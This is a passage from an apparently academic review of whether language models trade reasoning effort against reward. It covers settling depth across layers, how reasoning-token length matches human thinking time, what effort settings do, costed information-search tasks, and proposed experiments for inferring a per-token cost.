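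The definition is also less strict than Chen and colleagues intended. They track the smallest distance so far at each layer, but this minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the distance itself, so tracking it makes no difference. A prediction that comes close to the final one at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 33 still counts as settled at layer 10. Such reversals do occur. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains these methods to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranked first at layer 10. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens also assumes that intermediate layers store information in the format the output step uses, and it can show only correlations.

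Evidence that models settle on answers to harder problems in later layers is mixed. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models on family stories in which the answer followed from a chain of 2 to 10 relationships. In a few of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, though training on the task made the difference clearer. Csordás and colleagues (2025) had found no sign that models use their later layers for harder problems, but they averaged over all the tokens in an answer, whereas these stories required a one-token answer. In the 2026 study, Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the longest chains right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer.

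Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, compared depth with the time people take to read a word. They measured a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, at every layer. If $s_i$ is the surprisal after layer $i$ of $L$, the resolution depth is

$$D=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,|s_i-s_{i-1}|}{\sum_i |s_i-s_{i-1}|},\qquad v_i=\frac{i-\frac12}{L}.$$

If a word's surprisal falls from 8 to 4, 3, 3 and 2 across the layers of a four-layer network, its resolution depth is 0.29. If it goes from 8 to 8, 7, 6 and 2, the depth is 0.75, although the final surprisal is the same. The measure uses every change between layers, so it accounts for reversals.

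People read words with a high resolution depth more slowly than equally surprising words with a low one. Across eight collections of reading data and ten older models, adding resolution depth improved predictions of reading time by 0.00026 nats per word, about a third of the improvement from adding the model's uncertainty about the word. The gain varied between collections, and the average gain was not distinguishable from zero when the collections were treated as a sample. In seven of the eight collections, resolution depth improved predictions more than depths computed with the layers shuffled.

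Settling depth still doesn't measure resource use, because the network runs all its layers whether the prediction settles at layer 6 or layer 33, and the researcher has to run them all to find out which. In an early-exit model, settling earlier could save computation. In an ordinary model, settling depth could help explain where in the network a hard post is processed, but it can't be the resource use behind an inferred cost.

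### Reasoning tokens and human thinking time

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running models with reasoning switched on. Models also tend to use more of these tokens on harder problems, just as people tend to think for longer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues showed that the length of a model's reasoning predicts how long people take on the same problem. For DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between reasoning length and human time averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across the tasks' averages.

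Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule out the possibility that models recognise hard problems by their form. The study had 120 people and eight models choose the better of two explanations for a short story, on 160 items whose wording gave little clue to their difficulty. After adjusting for item length, the correlation between reasoning tokens and human response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 in the seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model told to think step by step, reached 0.20, which was not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. A single run is a noisy measure, and averaging 25 runs at a higher temperature raised the correlation for gpt-oss-20b from 0.41 to 0.55.

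These correlations don't show that a model weighs effort against reward. Adding three numbers takes more written steps than adding two, whatever a right answer is worth. Under costly attention, by contrast, a model would write more about the same problem when a right answer is worth more.

In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), Hu, Roshan and Varma gave four models records of several on–off variables and an outcome, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. With 3 variables there are 3 possible pairs, and with 16 there are 120. The models mostly tested one pair after another on small problems, but on larger ones they more often went through the records and eliminated every pair that each record ruled out. They switched less when the outcome depended on whether the two variables differed, a rule under which a single record eliminates fewer pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that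 "resource rationality", the efficient use of limited computation, emerges without any reward for saving tokens.

The models clearly adapt their method to the problem, but the study doesn't vary the penalty for writing more text or the reward for a right answer. It also doesn't show that the chosen method was the shorter one for each problem. A model could have learned from examples that people eliminate options when there are many, without weighing any costs. The models wrote steadily more text as the number of variables and records grew, but this would happen with any method that has to check them.

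Models also seem to keep reasoning when more of it is unlikely to help. *OckBench* reports that nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models generally used more tokens on harder problems, and often still wrote a great deal on problems they rarely solved. A rational agent may do this if it can't tell that a problem is beyond it, but the pattern makes it risky to infer from a high token count that a model judged the effort worthwhile.

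### What an effort setting changes

Most providers let users choose a level of reasoning effort, but what the levels mean depends on how the model was trained. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss learned to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt, while Qwen3 cuts reasoning off at a limit. Kimi K3's training penalised answers that exceeded a token budget. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained with an effort value and a cost for every token. Of these training methods, Inkling's gives the most direct reason to expect a model to behave as if each token had a cost.

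A higher setting usually improves accuracy somewhat. *Exstill* cites DeepSeek's figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when the setting went from 25 to 100, while its output tokens increased to about 2.5 times as many.

Sun and colleagues asked what users get for the extra money on individual tasks. They ran eight models at several settings on mathematics, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs, then compared costs only on the tasks a model solved at every setting. Mean cost on these tasks reached up to 42 times that of the lowest setting. In a more typical case, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost on software repairs rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Part of the increase came from longer reasoning, and part from taking 28 steps instead of 15, since the model processes the growing history again at each step. Turning reasoning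 off didn't reliably save money. In one case, on tasks that it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at the low setting, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

Since the models solved these tasks at every setting, even a 42-fold difference in spending would be invisible in state-dependent choice data.

The models also did not consistently beat random choice when they picked their own setting from the task description. This is evidence against the idea that a model can judge in advance how much effort a task warrants, though it could still estimate this as it works. Starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only after a failed check worked better. This method matched or beat the top setting's success rate for every model and benchmark, with a median saving of 41.5% on the science questions. However, it allows a second attempt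 and relies on an outside check of the first, and a platform moderating new posts would not have such a check.

Two studies show why researchers should record token counts rather than rely on the name of the reasoning-effort setting. Hu and Wang ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three settings and found that the match with human response times hardly changed. However, the number of tokens also hardly changed on arithmetic problems, and it changed only modestly on other tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as a ceiling and that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But by their own standard, a stable match is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the reasoning, and their statistical tests were inconclusive. Sun and colleagues describe effort as closer to a fixed multiplier, which fits the large cost differences in their data.

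*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that in Claude Opus 5, with its thinking option left at the default, a higher setting mainly made the model more likely to reason at all. Even at the maximum, it reasoned in only 21.8% of calls, so an average over such calls mixes answers with and without reasoning.

### Information with a posted price

When an experimenter sets the cost of each search, test or tool call, they can calculate when an agent should stop gathering information. Suppose a moderator earns 10 points for a right label and nothing for a wrong one, and half the posts are hateful. The moderator can look up earlier posts by the same author, each of which points to the right label 80% of the time, independently of the others.

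If the moderator guesses, it earns 5 points on average. If it buys one look-up and follows it, it earns 8 minus the price. It could also keep buying until one label leads by two. Two look-ups agree 68% of the time and otherwise cancel out, so this takes 2/0.68 = 2.9 look-ups on average. The label in the lead is then right with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94%. Comparing these payoffs gives the best rule at each price:

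| Price per look-up | Best rule | Average look-ups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 points | Guess | 0 | 50% |
| 0.73 to 3 points | Buy one and follow it | 1 | 80% |
| 0.23 to 0.73 points | Buy until one label leads by two | 2.9 | 94% |

Below 0.23 points, the moderator should wait for a lead of three or more.

This task can also test methods for inferring costs, because the true cost is known. If the price stays at one point and the reward doubles to 20, the best rule changes from buying one look-up to waiting for a lead of two, and accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. An observer who saw only the labels and rewards would conclude from the NIAC bounds that the better information costs between 1.4 and 2.8 points more per post. The actual difference is 1.9 look-ups, or 1.9 points, which is within these bounds. A single λ would fit less well, because one look-up carries 0.19 nats and costs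 5.2 points per nat, while waiting for a lead of two costs 6.3 points per nat.

If the agent switches rules at the wrong price, the difference between that price and the optimal one measures its error. Suppose a right label earns 10 points, and the agent stops waiting for a lead of two once a look-up costs more than 0.4 points, when the optimal threshold is 0.73. The agent behaves as if each look-up cost an extra 0.33 points. This could reflect the tokens needed to read the result, or a mistake about how reliable the look-ups are.

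*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether models follow such rules. In one game, a prize is in one of three boxes. The model can commit to a box or check one first, but each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor. Qwen3-8B followed the optimal strategy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probability for each box. It did so in 23% without those probabilities, but no player could reliably find the optimal strategy without them. For a fairer comparison, the same model followed the optimal strategy in 20% of games when it was given the probabilities but not allowed to reason.

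The benchmark stated in the main text isn't quite optimal. Its rule is to commit only if the most likely box has a probability above the discount factor. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.75, committing at once earns 0.70 on average, while checking as the rule requires earns 0.694. The rule is exact with two boxes, and the loss in this example is small, but in close cases an agent could look inefficient for making the better choice.

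Ding and colleagues also let the model search for documents before answering factual questions. Searching discounts the reward, so the model should search only when its chance of a right answer with the documents, multiplied by the fraction of the reward that remains, exceeds its chance without them. For example, if the documents give a 60% chance and searching halves the reward, the model should search when its chance of answering correctly from memory is below 30%. The prompted model adjusted only weakly to the size of the discount. When it couldn't reason, it searched on 97.7% of the questions, almost regardless of the discount. With a calibrated estimate of its own chance of being right, the reasoning model adapted much better, although its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

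The calibration matters for inferring costs. Before correction, the model's stated confidence was off by an average of 62 percentage points. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly but its confidence is 80%. It will answer without searching, and an observer who assumes its confidence is accurate will infer a very high search cost.

A program with a known cost would make a useful control. *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan et al., 2025) describes CuriosiTree, which chooses medical questions and tests by taking the information it expects to gain from each and subtracting λ times its price. The designer sets λ, which converts price into information, the reverse of the unit information cost. A researcher could infer λ from the program's queries alone and compare the estimate with the value in the code.

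### Testing whether the inferred cost is a resource

The experiment closest to a full test appears to be *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), by Cherep, Maes and Singh. Fourteen models chose between baskets of prizes and spent points for each hidden value they revealed. Their strategies varied widely: GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed almost nothing, while GPT-4o Mini often uncovered whole rows or columns. When each reveal took two points, GPT-5 earned 167 points, slightly more than people's 161. Cherep and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of some models and estimated the tokens used. In one condition, they estimated that GPT-5 used nearly 30 times as many tokens at low effort as at minimal effort. A validation study would also infer a cost from the models' choices and compare it with these token estimates, which Cherep and colleagues did not do.

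Such a study could give a model the same 900 posts at several rewards, with equal rewards for right answers in both states, and leave it free to decide how much to reason. It would record the label and the number of reasoning tokens for every post. Suppose the results were these:

| Points for a right label | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 300 |
| 2 | 86% | 500 |
| 4 | 90% | 800 |

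The choices imply that going from 80% to 86% costs between 0.06 and 0.12 points. That step took 200 tokens, so the implied cost is 0.30 to 0.60 points per thousand tokens. The next step costs between 0.08 and 0.16 points and took 300 tokens, which implies 0.27 to 0.53 points per thousand tokens. A single rate of, say, 0.4 points per thousand tokens fits both steps. If the later step had taken 3,000 tokens, no single rate would fit both.

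An agreement like this is encouraging but could be a coincidence, so the study should also test a prediction. If tokens already have an implicit price of 0.4 points per thousand, charging the model another 0.4 doubles the total price. Doubling the reward as well leaves the trade-off unchanged, so the model should use as many tokens as it would for half the reward without the charge. That means about 300 tokens at a reward of two points and about 500 at four. A model could also fail this test because it ignores prices stated in prompts.

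As another check, the researcher can fix the reward, run the same posts at each effort setting, and plot accuracy against tokens. If reasoning tokens explain the effect of the reward, a model that writes 500 tokens because of a higher reward should be about as accurate as one that writes 500 because of the setting. Higher accuracy under the higher reward, at the same number of tokens, would mean that the reward also affected accuracy in some other way, unless the model had moved tokens from easy posts to hard ones. With Inkling, the researcher could also test whether the inferred cost per token falls as the effort setting rises.

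The clearest evidence against the resource reading would be accuracy that still rises with the reward when reasoning is switched off. A model that must answer with one word does practically the same arithmetic at every reward, so its choices would imply a cost of better information even though it had used no extra computation. This would be a pseudo-cost in the strict sense. It would also count against the resource reading if tokens rose sharply with the reward while accuracy stayed flat, because the extra computation would increase the provider's bill without being detectable from the labels.

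Even when tokens and accuracy rise together, the model may only be imitating the care people take when large numbers are at stake. To test for this, the researcher can offer 11 points for a right label and 10 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and 0. A right label still earns one point more than a wrong one, so an agent that weighs benefits against costs should not change its behaviour, while a model that responds to the size of the numbers in the prompt would write more.

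The study also has to specify in advance which resource it means, because a researcher who tried tokens, dollars and seconds would probably find one that matched the inferred cost by chance. For a single label, reasoning tokens are a good measure. For an agent that takes many steps, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that raw token counts understate the resources used, because each request resends the earlier history and tools add delays and fees. They suggest measuring what a step contributes by removing it and rerunning the rest. Waiting can also matter more than fees. When Sun and colleagues valued users' time at the average American wage, it made up over 80% of GPT-5.6 Terra's total cost on command-line tasks.
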